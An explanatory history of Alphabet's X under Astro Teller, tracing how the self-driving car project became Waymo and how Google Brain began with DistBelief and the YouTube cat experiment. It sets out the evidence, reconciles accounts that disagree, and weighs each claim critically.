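# Astro Teller, X, and the early years of Google Brain and Waymo

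## How X was set up, and what Astro Teller did there

X is Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious, uncertain technology projects. Google founded it in 2010 as Google X, and it became a sister company of Google in 2015, when Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet. Astro Teller, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, has run X since about 2012 with the title Captain of Moonshots. X defines a moonshot as a project that combines a huge problem, a radical solution and a breakthrough technology. X calls it a graduation when a project leaves the laboratory to join Google, become an Alphabet company or become independent.

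Of the projects that graduated from X, Waymo and Google Brain matter most for artificial intelligence. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, grew out of a Google project known internally as Chauffeur and left X in December 2016. Google Brain was a research team that worked on neural networks, programs that are made of many simple connected units and learn from examples how strong each connection should be. Machine learning with many-layered networks is called deep learning. Brain began at X in 2011, moved to Google in late 2012 and merged into Google DeepMind in 2023.

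Teller came to X with a background in artificial intelligence. Popular Science's *Google [X]’s Astro Teller Sees The Future* lists two Stanford degrees, a 1998 doctorate in the subject from Carnegie Mellon, and two companies: BodyMedia (1999), which made wearable body monitors, and Cerebellum Capital (2008), a hedge fund that invested using statistical machine learning. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Astro Teller’s Interview* (2018), he called himself "an entrepreneur and an inventor" rather than a scientist. At X he has mostly worked on the organisation itself. He told Mahajan (2025), in *Astro Teller on the X approach to innovation*, that the moonshots take up perhaps a fifth of his time.

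### Founding and leadership

Google's self-driving car project is older than X. Waymo (2016) counts its prototypes' time on the road from 2009. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had long wanted a part of the company that would look for new problems rather than work on Google's existing ones, partly because they thought companies become rigid as they grow. In *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), an episode of X's own podcast, Teller recalled that before X was set up, the car project had a couple of people and no obvious department to belong to, which became "part of their excuse for making a home" for such work. Page and Brin asked Sebastian Thrun, the Stanford roboticist whom Page had already persuaded to attempt the car, to run the new laboratory.

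Thrun asked Teller in December 2009 to help set up X. In The Moonshot Podcast's *Driving The Future* (2025), Thrun remembered an equal partnership, and Teller corrected him, saying, "I reported to you." Thrun's one concrete piece of advice on Teller's first day was to ignore Thrun, his manager. Teller calls his role first mate.

Accounts differ on when Teller took charge. Popular Science and a 2014 International Business Times article date his directorship from 2010. Teller puts it later. He told the museum's interviewer that he moved from second in command to running X "in year two", and in 2026 he said that Thrun left after about two years to start Udacity, an online education company. *Inside X, Google's top-secret moonshot factory* (Franklin-Wallis, 2020) dates Thrun's departure to 2012. The 2012 date is better supported. When Thrun gave up his remaining Google post in August 2014, Teller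 thanked him for his advice to X "over the past couple years", which fits a handover in 2012. The 2010 date probably marks Teller's arrival.

Going by these dates, Teller started neither project. Chauffeur, the car project, was under way before he came to X. Brain began after the Stanford computer scientist Andrew Ng arrived at X, while Teller was still Thrun's deputy. Teller headed the laboratory for less than a year before Brain left and for at least four years before the car project did.

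Brad Stone reported in a Bloomberg Businessweek feature, excerpted by Gruber (2013), that Teller ran X's daily operations and answered to Brin, who spent most of his time on the technical details of several X projects. Teller compared Brin to Bruce Wayne and himself to Lucius Fox, who supplies Batman's equipment. Teller told Guizzo, in *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X, on the Future of AI*, that he formally became chief executive only with the Alphabet reorganisation. Page, Brin and three senior Alphabet executives still acted as an informal board.

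Thrun had modelled X on Skunk Works, where small groups of Lockheed engineers developed aircraft away from the company's management. In its early days, X had no finance staff and no reporting, and it banned PowerPoint. Thrun told team leaders to hire a few people they trusted. Google Glass, a computer built into spectacles, had five or six people for a long time, and the car had about ten for a year and a half. Hardly anyone at Google knew that X existed. The New York Times described the laboratory in November 2011, and AppleInsider's *NYT offers a peek inside Google's secret, robot-filled 'X' labs* repeated its finding that many Google employees had been unaware of it.

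Obi Felten, who moved to X from Google in 2012, told Franklin-Wallis that X had been "like the Wild West", with "almost no process whatsoever". Teller hired her to help build a process.

### How X handles a project

*The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016) gives the fullest description of what they built. An idea has to address a problem that affects millions or billions of people, propose a technology that sounds like science fiction, and have at least a glimmer of hope of succeeding within five to ten years. Teller told Mahajan that X turns down proposals that sound reasonable because somebody else will take them on. X also turns down good causes that cannot become profitable businesses. A proposal for a time machine would fail too, because nobody can name a first step towards building one.

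A group called Rapid Evaluation takes the ideas that pass. Its investigators first get a few weeks and a few thousand dollars to find an idea's biggest risks, and they quickly reject many dozens of ideas this way. For the rest, a couple of people spend a few months on prototypes and on what X calls techno-economics, meaning whether the idea could make money at realistic costs. A handful then reach the Foundry, a stage that X added in the summer of 2015 under Felten. Foundry projects last about a year and usually have fewer than ten people, and X expects half of the projects to end there. X hires a general manager and sets up a full project only after the Foundry stage.

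X teams are supposed to work on the hardest part of a project first, a rule Teller repeated for years before he found a way to make it stick. *Tackle the Monkey First* (Teller, 2016) illustrates the rule with the task of teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. Some people will build the pedestal first to have something to show the boss, but anyone can build a pedestal, and it is useless without a talking monkey. So X turns a team's largest risks into its milestones, and gives the team more money or staff for removing one of those risks, not for visible progress on the easy parts. Loon, a project to provide internet access from balloons, first had to make balloons that lasted three months, and then had to make the whole system cheaper.

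The hardest part of a project, which X calls the monkey, varies. Teller told Guizzo that X wrote no early business plan for the car because a self-driving car would change so much that no detail of a plan could make the project fail. The airborne wind turbines depended on the cost of each unit of energy, so X had to calculate that early.

Teams also agree at the start on "kill signals", results that would lead them to stop. Teller's usual example is Foghorn, whose team made carbon-neutral fuel from seawater but shelved the work because they could not see how to match the price of petrol within five to ten years.

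Few people volunteer to end their own project, and Teller regards this as the real difficulty. In a talk at Stanford, Teller (2016), in *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots [Entire Talk]* described how X brings a team that does so on stage for applause, then gives its members bonuses and time off. He also described asking a group of about thirty who would quit X and give their project eighteen years if necessary. He had his own hand up, but no one else raised theirs. He left the room, and about three hours later the group told him that the project was good but not great and that they should stop. The choice was less free than he makes it sound, because he was the group's acting manager at the time and, by his own account, could already sense where things were heading.

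Teller's assurance that people will have other work at X when their projects end also has limits. In 2016 he told Guizzo that talented people whose projects stop help to start the next one. In 2025 he told Mahajan that he could not guarantee a job to an electrochemist whose project had ended, because X might not need another electrochemist. The later answer is more candid, but the lack of a guarantee gives specialists a reason to keep a weak project going.

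Not every project goes through every stage. Teller admitted to Fortune in 2014 that Page and Brin sometimes said "Trust me on this one", and their favourites then skipped parts of the process. X can also be slow to stop a project. In 2015 Teller told Popular Science that X had just closed an unannounced project after more than two years, with about twenty people working on it.

In June 2026, Teller said X had started and killed about 2,000 ideas in 16 years, though the count depends on what qualifies as an idea. In 2025 he gave the same figure in DLD's *Radical Innovation*, but for ideas X had evaluated. According to his August 2026 account, X evaluates hundreds of ideas every year, which would come to several thousand in total. Presumably X drops many within hours and doesn't count them. The success rate he gives also varies, from 1% in the DLD interview to a "2% hit rate" later that year,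 according to Malik (2025), in *CEO of Alphabet’s X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot*. These figures support the claim that X drops nearly everything it tries, but they are too imprecise to show that it has become better at choosing.

X's two famous graduates, Brain and Waymo, did not come up through the sequence of stages that Teller describes. Google's founders chose the car project themselves. It began as Chauffeur in 2009, and Brain began in 2011, before Felten arrived and well before the Foundry existed. When asked on TechStuff's *An Innovation Playground w/ Astro Teller* (2025) what set the two apart from the failures, Teller said they had survived X's pressure tests. He also said that X is not much better than chance at picking winners in advance. The car team did have to prove itself in its first year, on a set of difficult California roads.

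### Two meanings of "incubator"

When Waymo left in December 2016, Teller (2016) called X "an incubator of moonshots" in *Graduation Day*. In June 2026, he said the first thing a new employee needs to know is that "we are not an incubator".

The second remark is about loyalty. A business incubator houses young companies whose founders fight for their own venture, as they should. At X, in Teller's stock example, someone working on a teleporter belongs to X's team, not the teleporter's, and must be willing to say that the project should stop. Teller wants to solve as many large problems as possible per dollar, and the teleporter is one option among a hundred. He had explained his reasoning at more length to TechStuff, saying that in "an actual incubator" he would understand people who used the host's resources to launch their own venture, but that at X such a person is working against everybody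 else.

Nine days before that TechStuff interview came out, Teller had said in his narration for The Moonshot Podcast that the car team had needed "a home, a place to incubate". He uses the word loosely to mean shelter and strictly to mean a kind of institution that he does not want X to be, so the two remarks do not show a change of mind. The loose sense suits the car project rather well. It came to X with a goal, a team and the backing of Google's founders, and its leader also ran the laboratory, so its selection was far from dispassionate.

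### The ways out

X aims to take a project from an idea to a working concept. Once a team is ready to polish a product or expand its operations, it is supposed to leave, and X marks its departure with mortarboards and diplomas. Google took in Brain, Glass and GCam, the camera software that later went into its Pixel phones. Verily, which works in life sciences, became an Alphabet company in 2015, followed by Waymo in 2016 and the drone delivery service Wing in 2018. Teams can also become independent companies. An early example was Flux, a startup formed by a team that wrote software for designing green buildings.

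X has preferred turning projects into new Alphabet companies to sending them back to Google. "Our product is producing new Alphabet entities", Teller told Guizzo in 2016. In 2025 he told Mahajan that Alphabet would be very satisfied if X never sent anything back to Google again. By that standard, Waymo was the kind of result X wanted, and Brain's move into Google was a side benefit. But Teller added that X was increasingly placing projects outside Alphabet altogether. He explained to TechStuff that projects there can raise money from the market, find strategic partners and move faster, while Alphabet keeps a large minority share.

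Teller (2026), in *Bringing Moonshots to Market*, describes X's current arrangement for funding projects outside Alphabet. By 2024 several teams had solved their main technical problems but served particular industries. Tidal, which worked on aquaculture, made no sense as a part of Google or as an Alphabet company, and X could not keep it indefinitely because X does early-stage work. X and Alphabet made an agreement with Series X Capital, an independent venture fund founded by the investor Gideon Yu. The fund gets the first outside look at X's projects and in return invests only in them. Alphabet keeps a significant stake in each new company.

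In the 18 months before August 2026, Series X backed Taara (internet connectivity), Chorus (AI for supply chains) and Anori (AI for housing and development). In March 2026 it also led a funding round for Verily, which had left X to become an Alphabet company and is now outside the group, with Alphabet as a minority shareholder.

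## How the self-driving car project grew at X and became Waymo

### Page's request and the ten routes

In 2005 Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team whose car, Stanley, won a 132-mile desert race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But when Larry Page asked him in 2009 to build a car that could drive itself anywhere, he refused. The desert course had been empty, and Thrun thought the same technology would kill somebody on Market Street in San Francisco.

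Page kept returning to the idea. In Freakonomics Radio's *Are Human Drivers Finally Obsolete?* (2026), Thrun recalled that Page eventually seemed to give in and asked only for the technical reason the car was impossible, so that he could explain it to Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive. Thrun went home and could not think of one. He told the same story in Thirty Minute Mentors' *Waymo Founder Sebastian Thrun*, where he said Chauffeur was born when he admitted this. Both accounts come from Thrun, but they are easier to believe because they show that he was wrong.

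Page and Brin set the team two targets. One was to drive 100,000 miles safely on public roads. The other, which the team called the Larry 1K, was to complete each of ten 100-mile routes without the safety driver taking over. The founders searched Google Maps for difficult roads. Andrew Chatham, an engineer who joined in 2009, told The Moonshot Podcast that one route ran up El Camino, through about 140 intersections with traffic lights, and that another zigzagged across every possible bridge.

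The team of about ten bought eight Toyota Priuses and fitted them with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They started from software that Stanford had written for a later DARPA race. A safety driver rode in each car with a colleague who watched a display of what the software was detecting. On the first expressway outing, the car weaved from side to side by a foot or two, a basic fault that nobody had noticed on the wide runway where they had been testing.

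By autumn 2010 the team had finished all ten routes, in little more than a year instead of the two they had expected. They could attempt a route as often as they liked and needed only one clean run, so the test did not show that the car could handle those roads every time, as it would have to without a safety driver.

### The employee trial

The ten routes had given the team a clear goal but no product. Chris Urmson, who ran the project day to day, remembered the mood after the celebrations as "okay, and now what?" Thrun recalled long debates over whether the technology should assist drivers or replace them. At one point Google discussed buying Tesla, then worth about $2 billion.

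John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, told reporters in 2017 that highway driving had looked like the quickest way to a product (Dave, 2017, *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel*). The car would steer, brake and accelerate on the freeway, and the driver would take over in difficult situations.

In autumn 2012 the team lent its Lexus cars to volunteers from other parts of Google for commuting. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the project's own account, says that volunteers drove to the freeway and merged manually, then settled into one lane and switched the system on. They signed forms promising to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment, and they knew that cameras were filming them. Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* adds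 that Google had threatened to take the feature away from anyone who broke the rules.

The volunteers liked it, and all said their commutes were less tiring. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But the volunteers did not watch the road. One man turned round at 65 miles per hour to search the back seat for his laptop because he wanted to charge his phone. Chatham described people falling asleep, doing their make-up and using two phones at once. The team stopped the trial early.

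Engineers call the underlying difficulty the handoff problem. A driver who has stopped watching needs time to take control and then work out what is happening on the road. Waymo's account cites a Virginia Tech study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely. In a US government study, some took as long as 17 seconds, in which a car at highway speed travels more than a quarter of a mile. Krafcik thought improving the system would make the problem worse because people would trust it more.

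According to Krafcik, the company decided a couple of days after the napping incident to work only on cars that needed no human intervention. He had not yet joined, so he was passing on the company's version. Waymo's 2015 account adds a second motive, serving people who cannot drive at all. Chatham called the trial "a huge pivot moment" and said the team then aimed for Level 4, the industry's term for a car that handles all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions.

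Teller gave the best-known public explanation of the decision at the South by Southwest festival in March 2015. According to a report of the talk reproduced by techyes, he called the idea that people could be a reliable backup for the system "a total fallacy". He also conceded that Google "probably could have made a lot of money" selling the highway system. D'Addario's *The Cars Performed Flawlessly. The People Did Not* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, in which Teller called the discovery an "existential" blow to the team. Teller was running X by the time of the trial, but none of these accounts attributes the decision to him.

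His claim that the cars had performed flawlessly is harder to accept. Google had told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage, and Urmson said in 2014 that some employees "would basically trust the technology more than it was ready to be trusted" (Pritchard, 2014, *Google to build prototype of truly driverless car*). Urmson's version is also the better argument, because a driver's inattention is dangerous only if the car sometimes needs the driver.

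### The case for driver assistance

Carmakers preferred to automate driving in steps. By 2014 they were selling cars that helped drivers stay in lane and avoid collisions, and several expected to offer cars by 2020 that could drive themselves in certain conditions. Drivers could benefit from each improvement, as Google's own volunteers had, without waiting for engineers to solve every problem of city traffic.

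Experts also disagreed about whether removing the driver would make the car safer. Nadine Sarter, who studies how people work with automation, told 99% Invisible's *Johnnycab (Automation Paradox, pt. 2)* that a car still needed a driver who at least had the opportunity to intervene. Urmson answered that leaving the driver out removes "a part of the system that you can't design".

Companies that sell driver assistance have tried to keep the driver attentive instead. According to Matousek, Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to keep their hands on the steering wheel, while Cadillac's Super Cruise let them take their hands off but required them to watch the road. Mary Cummings, a Duke professor who studies how people interact with automated driving, doubted that such rules could work because she thought people could never intervene reliably enough. Just Auto reported that US crash investigators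 found Tesla's design had let a driver disengage from driving for long periods.

That finding supports Google's worry, but the employee trial proves less than Teller claimed. The published accounts offer anecdotes and some video, but don't give the number of drivers or how often they looked away. Google also relied on signed promises and a camera in the trial, and by its own account only "did spend some time thinking" about features that would keep drivers engaged. The trial is good evidence that instructions and filming do not keep people attentive, but weak evidence about whether a car that checks the driver's eyes and responds would do so.

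### Firefly

After giving up on using a human as backup, the team built Firefly, a small, rounded electric two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. Teller presented the design as a way to commit the team to this decision. He said in Scientific American's *Why Some of Google's Coolest Projects Flop Badly* that they had to make it "hyper-clear to ourselves" that relying on people would not work, and that building such a car was the only way to do that.

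Chatham's 2025 account differs from Teller's, placing Firefly first and the freeway work after it as an "interlude". The earlier evidence supports Teller. Urmson told reporters in May 2014 that Google had begun developing the prototype more than a year before, after lending cars to employees. Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) dates the first paper models to 2013. The sources also disagree slightly about when the trial took place. Waymo's 2015 account and Teller both place it in autumn 2012, but a company spokeswoman told Reuters that the filmed tests took place in 2013. Both dates can be right if the trial began in the autumn and continued into the new year. Most likely, therefore, the trial began in late 2012, the first Firefly designs followed in 2013, and Google announced the prototype publicly in May 2014.

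Google planned to build 100 of the cars. California law complicated the design by requiring test cars to have a steering wheel and pedals so that a test driver could take control. Teller explained in his 2015 talk that Firefly also had to have mirrors and a windscreen wiper, though nobody inside would be driving. The prototypes reached public roads that summer.

Waymo later said it had never meant to mass-produce Firefly. Building a car from scratch let the engineers work out where to put the sensors and what controls a passenger needs. They put the lidar and cameras in a dome on the roof, where the sensors could see furthest, and Waymo kept the dome on its later cars.

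### Mahan's ride and the graduation

On 20 October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone in a Firefly through everyday traffic in Austin, Texas, from a park to a doctor's office. In 2012 he had sat in the driver's seat of one of the project's Priuses, with a test driver beside him and a police escort, and in 2014 he had ridden in a closed car park. In Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one*, the test driver from 2012 describes watching the 2015 ride from the pavement as the Firefly dealt with four-way stops, a school bus and a pedestrian pushing a pram.

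Waymo called this the world's first fully self-driven ride and "the signal" that it could begin turning a research project into a company. One trip in a slow car is weak evidence of readiness. Test drivers went back to supervising the fleet, which covered another million miles over the following months. Google's figures for the period, reported by Fortune (2016), are more informative. Drivers had taken control 69 times for safety reasons. In Google's simulations of those events, the car would have touched another object in 13 of them. Only five of the 13 came from the 370,000 miles driven in 11 months of 2015, so the system was improving. In February 2016 one of the cars hit a bus at about two miles per hour.

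Google made the Austin ride public more than a year later, when it announced Waymo. Brad Templeton, who had worked on the project starting in 2010, suggested in *Google car is now Waymo* on 4brad that the company might have been responding to the publicity for Uber's and nuTonomy's public rides.

In his post of 13 December 2016, Teller explained why Waymo was leaving X. Waymo now had to sell a service and run a company, which he thought it could do better outside a laboratory devoted to prototypes, and X could spend its resources on other projects. The separation was already under way earlier that year, when Teller said in Outlook Business' *How do big ideas get turned into reality?* that Verily had taken a year to graduate from X and that the car group was going through the same process.

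Templeton also thought a separate company would have more freedom to take risks than a unit of a very large one. Some engineers had been impatient for years. Don Burnette, who had worked on the car's motion planning, told Freakonomics Radio that money at Google felt infinite, so nobody had to make hard decisions about customers or markets. He recalled that when Uber started working on self-driving cars, he thought a competitor would "eat our lunch". He left in 2016 to join a start-up founded by his colleague Anthony Levandowski, which Uber soon bought.

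A less flattering explanation for the graduation also circulated. A reader of Templeton's blog posted a translated press article, credited to the Chilean newspaper El Mercurio, which said that Page had decided to end Chauffeur with the support of Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, and that Google would work with carmakers instead. Templeton replied that he saw no sign of a retreat, and that some sites had misread a story in The Information, a technology newsletter, about Google using cars with steering wheels. An article posted in a comment thread is poor evidence of what Page and Porat wanted, but Waymo did give up building its own car and move towards carmakers' vehicles, while keeping the goal of full autonomy. It already had an agreement with Fiat Chrysler, and in June 2017 it replaced Firefly with Chrysler Pacifica minivans, which could travel at full speed and which a carmaker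 could mass-produce.

### What the project cost

The project's cost before it became Waymo is usually put at $1.1 billion, a figure that became public by accident. In 2017 Waymo sued Uber, alleging that Levandowski had taken its trade secrets with him. Shawn Bananzadeh, a financial analyst at Waymo, testified in a deposition that August about how the company had valued those secrets. Every dollar amount in the published transcript was blacked out except one, in a question from Uber's lawyer. IEEE Spectrum found that figure and reported it in *Google Has Spent Over $1.1 Billion on Self-Driving Tech*.

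Bananzadeh said that the estimate captured "the entire program spend from inception", which he clarified as 2009 to the end of 2015. Waymo had assigned the same $1.1 billion to each of several trade secrets, reasoning that they were all part of one system. Another defendant called this way of calculating damages "entirely speculative". That objection was to charging the whole cost of the programme to a single secret, and it doesn't make the total wrong, although Waymo did have an interest in a large number. Taken at face value, the figure comes to about $160 million a year, and it leaves out 2016, the project's last year at X.

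### "In the home stretch"

Teller wrote in his graduation post that fully self-driving cars were "finally in the home stretch toward saving lives". Fortune (2015) had reported a more definite goal of commercialising the technology by 2020.

Waymo started a commercial service in parts of Arizona in 2018, but only for selected users and with backup drivers behind the wheel. It opened a driverless service to the public there in 2020, nearly four years after Teller's post. About two-thirds of the time between the project's start in 2009 and that launch had passed when it left X. Google met its 2020 goal in one area, but a service that people in many cities could use was further off than "home stretch" suggested. Chatham said that even when the team thought it had solved the safety problems, it was not "even close to done". For example, picking people up and dropping them off without blocking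 traffic turned out to need a lot of work.

Waymo has grown much faster since. In March 2025, it operated in four cities and gave more than 150,000 rides a week. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that by September 2026 it had opened to the public in 14 cities, after adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reports that in late October it was adding that coverage across five areas. California's regulator counted 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, points out that nearly half the miles Waymo drives carry no passenger, which matters for its costs and for Thrun's hope that shared robotaxis would free cities from parked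 cars.

The claim about saving lives depends on comparing Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar trips. People often don't report minor collisions, so comparisons of serious crashes are more useful. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, Waymo had about 80% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and about 90% fewer that caused a serious injury than human drivers, according to company data reported by Freakonomics Radio in March 2026. Waymo collects and publishes the data itself, but independent experts who examined them had only small quibbles with the method.

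Fatal crashes are too rare to support the same confidence. Human drivers cause slightly more than one per 100 million miles. By March 2026 Waymo's cars had driven over 200 million miles and had been in two fatal crashes, neither of which they appeared to have caused. A driver no safer than the average human would be expected to cause at least two fatal crashes over that distance, but would have up to about a 14% chance of causing none. At 300 million miles that chance falls to 5% or less, which is probably why some academics name that distance as the threshold.

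Waymo's cars still make mistakes. Some drove past stopped school buses in Austin, and in January 2026 one struck a child in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to under 6 miles per hour. Police said the child was unhurt. The cars have no driver on board, but they still get help from remote workers, who cannot drive them and instead answer questions when the software cannot interpret a situation.

### Deep learning in the car

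Chatham said the work took so long because the team could not have built today's service without the advances in deep learning that he dates from around 2014. In his view, the team had been far too optimistic. In 2009, he said, the software used "almost zero machine learning". He could think of perhaps one component that had learned from data, and the rest was handwritten code and rules of thumb. Waymo now uses machine learning in nearly every part of the system.

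Burnette's early work shows the limits of handwritten rules. He tried to work out how fast a car should take a bend, which depends on how much sideways acceleration passengers will tolerate. On a curving slip road they accepted about 2 metres per second squared. In a U-turn at the end of a residential street, the comfortable limit was about 0.75, although the physical force on the body feels the same. Driving has too many such cases for engineers to write a separate rule for each. Burnette said the field eventually turned to machine learning to infer what drivers do, without working out why they do it.

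Thrun remembers more continuity, saying that training on large amounts of data "was with us from the get-go" and grew in importance. Stanley did learn in 2005 which ground was safe to drive on, by comparing camera images of the ground ahead with how bumpy the ride turned out to be. But Chatham was describing the Google car's code, and his account is more specific.

Google Brain contributed to the change. According to Freakonomics Radio, Brain researchers worked with the car team on predicting when another vehicle was about to switch lanes and on detecting pedestrians more reliably. The program doesn't say when this happened or how much the car improved, so Brain's share of Waymo's progress is hard to estimate. If Chatham is right that deep learning began to matter for the car around 2014, most of this collaboration took place after Brain had moved to Google, and the two teams' time together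 at X contributed little to it.

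## How Google Brain began at X and why it moved to Google

### Ng's case for larger networks

When the car project began in 2009, most AI researchers had lost interest in neural networks. Conferences favoured papers with clever mathematics, and researchers could expect little credit for simply making an existing network bigger. But Adam Coates, a student in Andrew Ng's group at Stanford, had compared models of different sizes, and every kind the group tried got better as it grew.

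Ng discussed this history with Teller in The Moonshot Podcast's *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Google Brain* (2025). According to Tokenless's summary of the conversation, senior colleagues had told Ng that working on scale was a bad career move. His second unpopular idea was that one general learning algorithm might handle images, sound and text given the right data, while most of the field was writing specialised programs for each. He saw a hint of this in animal experiments where brain tissue that normally handles hearing learned to handle sight after scientists rerouted the nerves.

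Ng wanted neural networks a hundred or a thousand times larger than the ones in his laboratory, and Google had the computers to train them. Sebastian Thrun, who then ran X, encouraged him to pitch the idea to Larry Page, and Ng gives Thrun much of the credit for getting the project started. Thrun must at least have agreed to house it at X. Page's reply is less clear.

### The founders and their backers

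Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, had built much of the software that runs its data centres. He is usually said to have learned about the project when he ran into Ng in a Google kitchen. He needed little persuading. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean recalled writing his undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks on many processors at once. His department's parallel computer had 32 processors, too few for any real problem. He thought neural networks were the right approach but that "we just needed way more compute than we had then".

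Greg Corrado, a Google researcher trained in neuroscience, is usually counted as the third founder. He is listed second, after Dean, on the paper describing the team's software, but the paper doesn't specify what each of its twelve authors contributed, so his work is hard to separate from theirs.

Quoc Le, one of Ng's doctoral students, joined the project as its first intern around April 2011, when it had four or five people. At Stanford, he had found that adding data and computing power improved his neural networks more than anything else he tried. He became the lead author of the paper on the cat experiment.

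Dean says he started working on neural networks at Google in late 2011. The first version of the cat paper, which he co-wrote, is from December 2011. Either he started somewhat earlier than he remembers, or the team got its software working on a thousand machines within a few months.

*Brain*, X's own account of the project, describes what the team got there as "space and time" and gives no budget. X was still part of Google, so Google paid for the work. Most of what made the project unusual came from outside X: Dean's time, the data centres, and a vast supply of YouTube video. X contributed Thrun as a sponsor and a place where an outside professor could pursue an unfashionable idea before any product depended on it. That support mattered because Dean had believed in large networks for two decades but, by his own account, began working on them at Google only in 2011, when Ng's project gave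 him the opportunity.

The software paper thanks Thrun for advice and support but doesn't mention Teller, who was his deputy when the project began. Scientists mostly use acknowledgments to thank people for technical help, so Teller's absence is weak evidence of who managed the project, though it is consistent with Thrun having sponsored it.

### How DistBelief trained a network on many machines

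The team's first job was to write DistBelief, software that could train one network on a large part of a data centre. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) describes the software.

A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, mainly the strengths of its connections. To train it, a program runs a small batch of examples through the network and measures the error. It then works out, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter went up slightly. Together, these slopes are called the gradient. The program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error, then takes the next batch. Engineers call this stochastic gradient descent. Each batch has to start from the parameters that the previous batch produced, so adding machines does not automatically make training faster.

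Other groups were using GPUs, graphics chips that do many calculations at once. But GPUs of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and the largest network in the DistBelief paper had 1.7 billion parameters, which alone take up 6.8 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each. Ng's team also didn't use GPUs because Google's ordinary processors worked so well together that people worried about managing a mixture of machines.

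DistBelief first split a single network across several machines. In an image network, one machine might hold the units for the left side of the picture, another the middle and a third the right. Each machine computes its own units and sends a message only when a connection crosses into another machine's part. This works best when units connect mainly to their neighbours. Dean and colleagues found that the 1.7-billion-parameter image network trained more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. A speech network with 42 million parameters, in which every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, was fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one. Adding more machines slowed it down because they spent too much time exchanging messages.

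Splitting the network was not enough for the amount of data involved, so DistBelief also ran several copies of the whole network at once, each on a different share of the examples. The copies shared one set of parameters, which was divided among a group of machines called the parameter server. Each copy fetched the latest values, processed a batch, sent back its gradient and went on to the next batch. The server applied each gradient as soon as it arrived. No copy waited for another, so a slow or broken machine held up only its own copy. The team named this method Downpour.

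A network with one parameter shows what can go wrong. It multiplies its input by a number *w*, and the correct output is always three times the input, so training should bring *w* to 3. The server holds *w* = 1, and copies A and B both fetch that value.

- A gets an example with input 1 and correct output 3. It predicts 1, which is 2 too low. For half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or −2.
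- B gets input 2 and correct output 6. It predicts 2, which is 4 too low, so its gradient is −8.
- The step size is 0.1. A's gradient arrives first and raises *w* to 1.2. B's then adds 0.8, and *w* becomes 2.0.

B worked from a value that was out of date. If it had waited for A and started from 1.2, its gradient would have been −7.2 and *w* would have ended at 1.92. The difference is small here but can become serious with more copies. If ten copies fetched *w* = 1 and worked on B's example, their combined updates would push *w* to 9. Ten updates made one after another, each from the latest value, would bring it to about 2.99.

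Dean and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had a good theoretical reason to think this would be safe in a deep network, but they found that it worked remarkably well in practice with two precautions. They trained a single copy for a while before starting the others, and they used Adagrad, a method that gives every parameter its own step size and shrinks it as that parameter's past gradients add up. After ten gradients of equal size, the step is about a third as large as the first, which limits the kind of overshoot in the example.

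The team also built an alternative, Sandblaster, in which a coordinator handed out small pieces of a very large batch and gave more of them to faster machines. On the speech task, Sandblaster with 2,000 copies was quicker than most of the other methods, but Downpour with Adagrad and 200 copies beat it. The cluster reached the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. Because this compares many machines with one chip, it is evidence that DistBelief saved researchers time, as intended, but not that it was an economical way to train a network of that size.

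*Google DistBelief paper* (2017), a blog post reviewing the work five years later, points out that DistBelief could not spread training over many GPUs and that newer systems had long since surpassed it. The parameter server, which the DistBelief paper had introduced to deep learning, was still in use.

### The cat experiment

The team became famous for an experiment that tested whether a network could learn to recognise a kind of object without being told what it was. Face detectors at the time learned from pictures in which people had marked the faces. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) describes training a network without any labels.

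The researchers took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and reduced it to 200 by 200 pixels. Their network was an autoencoder, which is trained to convert an image into an internal code and rebuild the image from it. A penalty during training kept most of the internal units inactive for any one image, so the network had to find a few features that described each image well. Earlier autoencoders had mostly found simple features such as edges.

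This network had nine layers and a billion parameters, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. Each copy used 169 machines. The team ran five copies, which took up 845 of the cluster's 1,000 machines, and training took three days.

Then they looked for a unit that responded to faces. They showed the network 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces, and checked how well each unit separated the faces from everything else. They did the same for human bodies and for cats. The table gives the percentage of images sorted correctly.

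| | Always answering "no" | Same network, untrained | Best simple filter | Best unit after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.8 | 67.0 | 74.0 | 81.7 |
| Human bodies | 64.8 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 76.7 |
| Cats | 64.8 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 74.8 |

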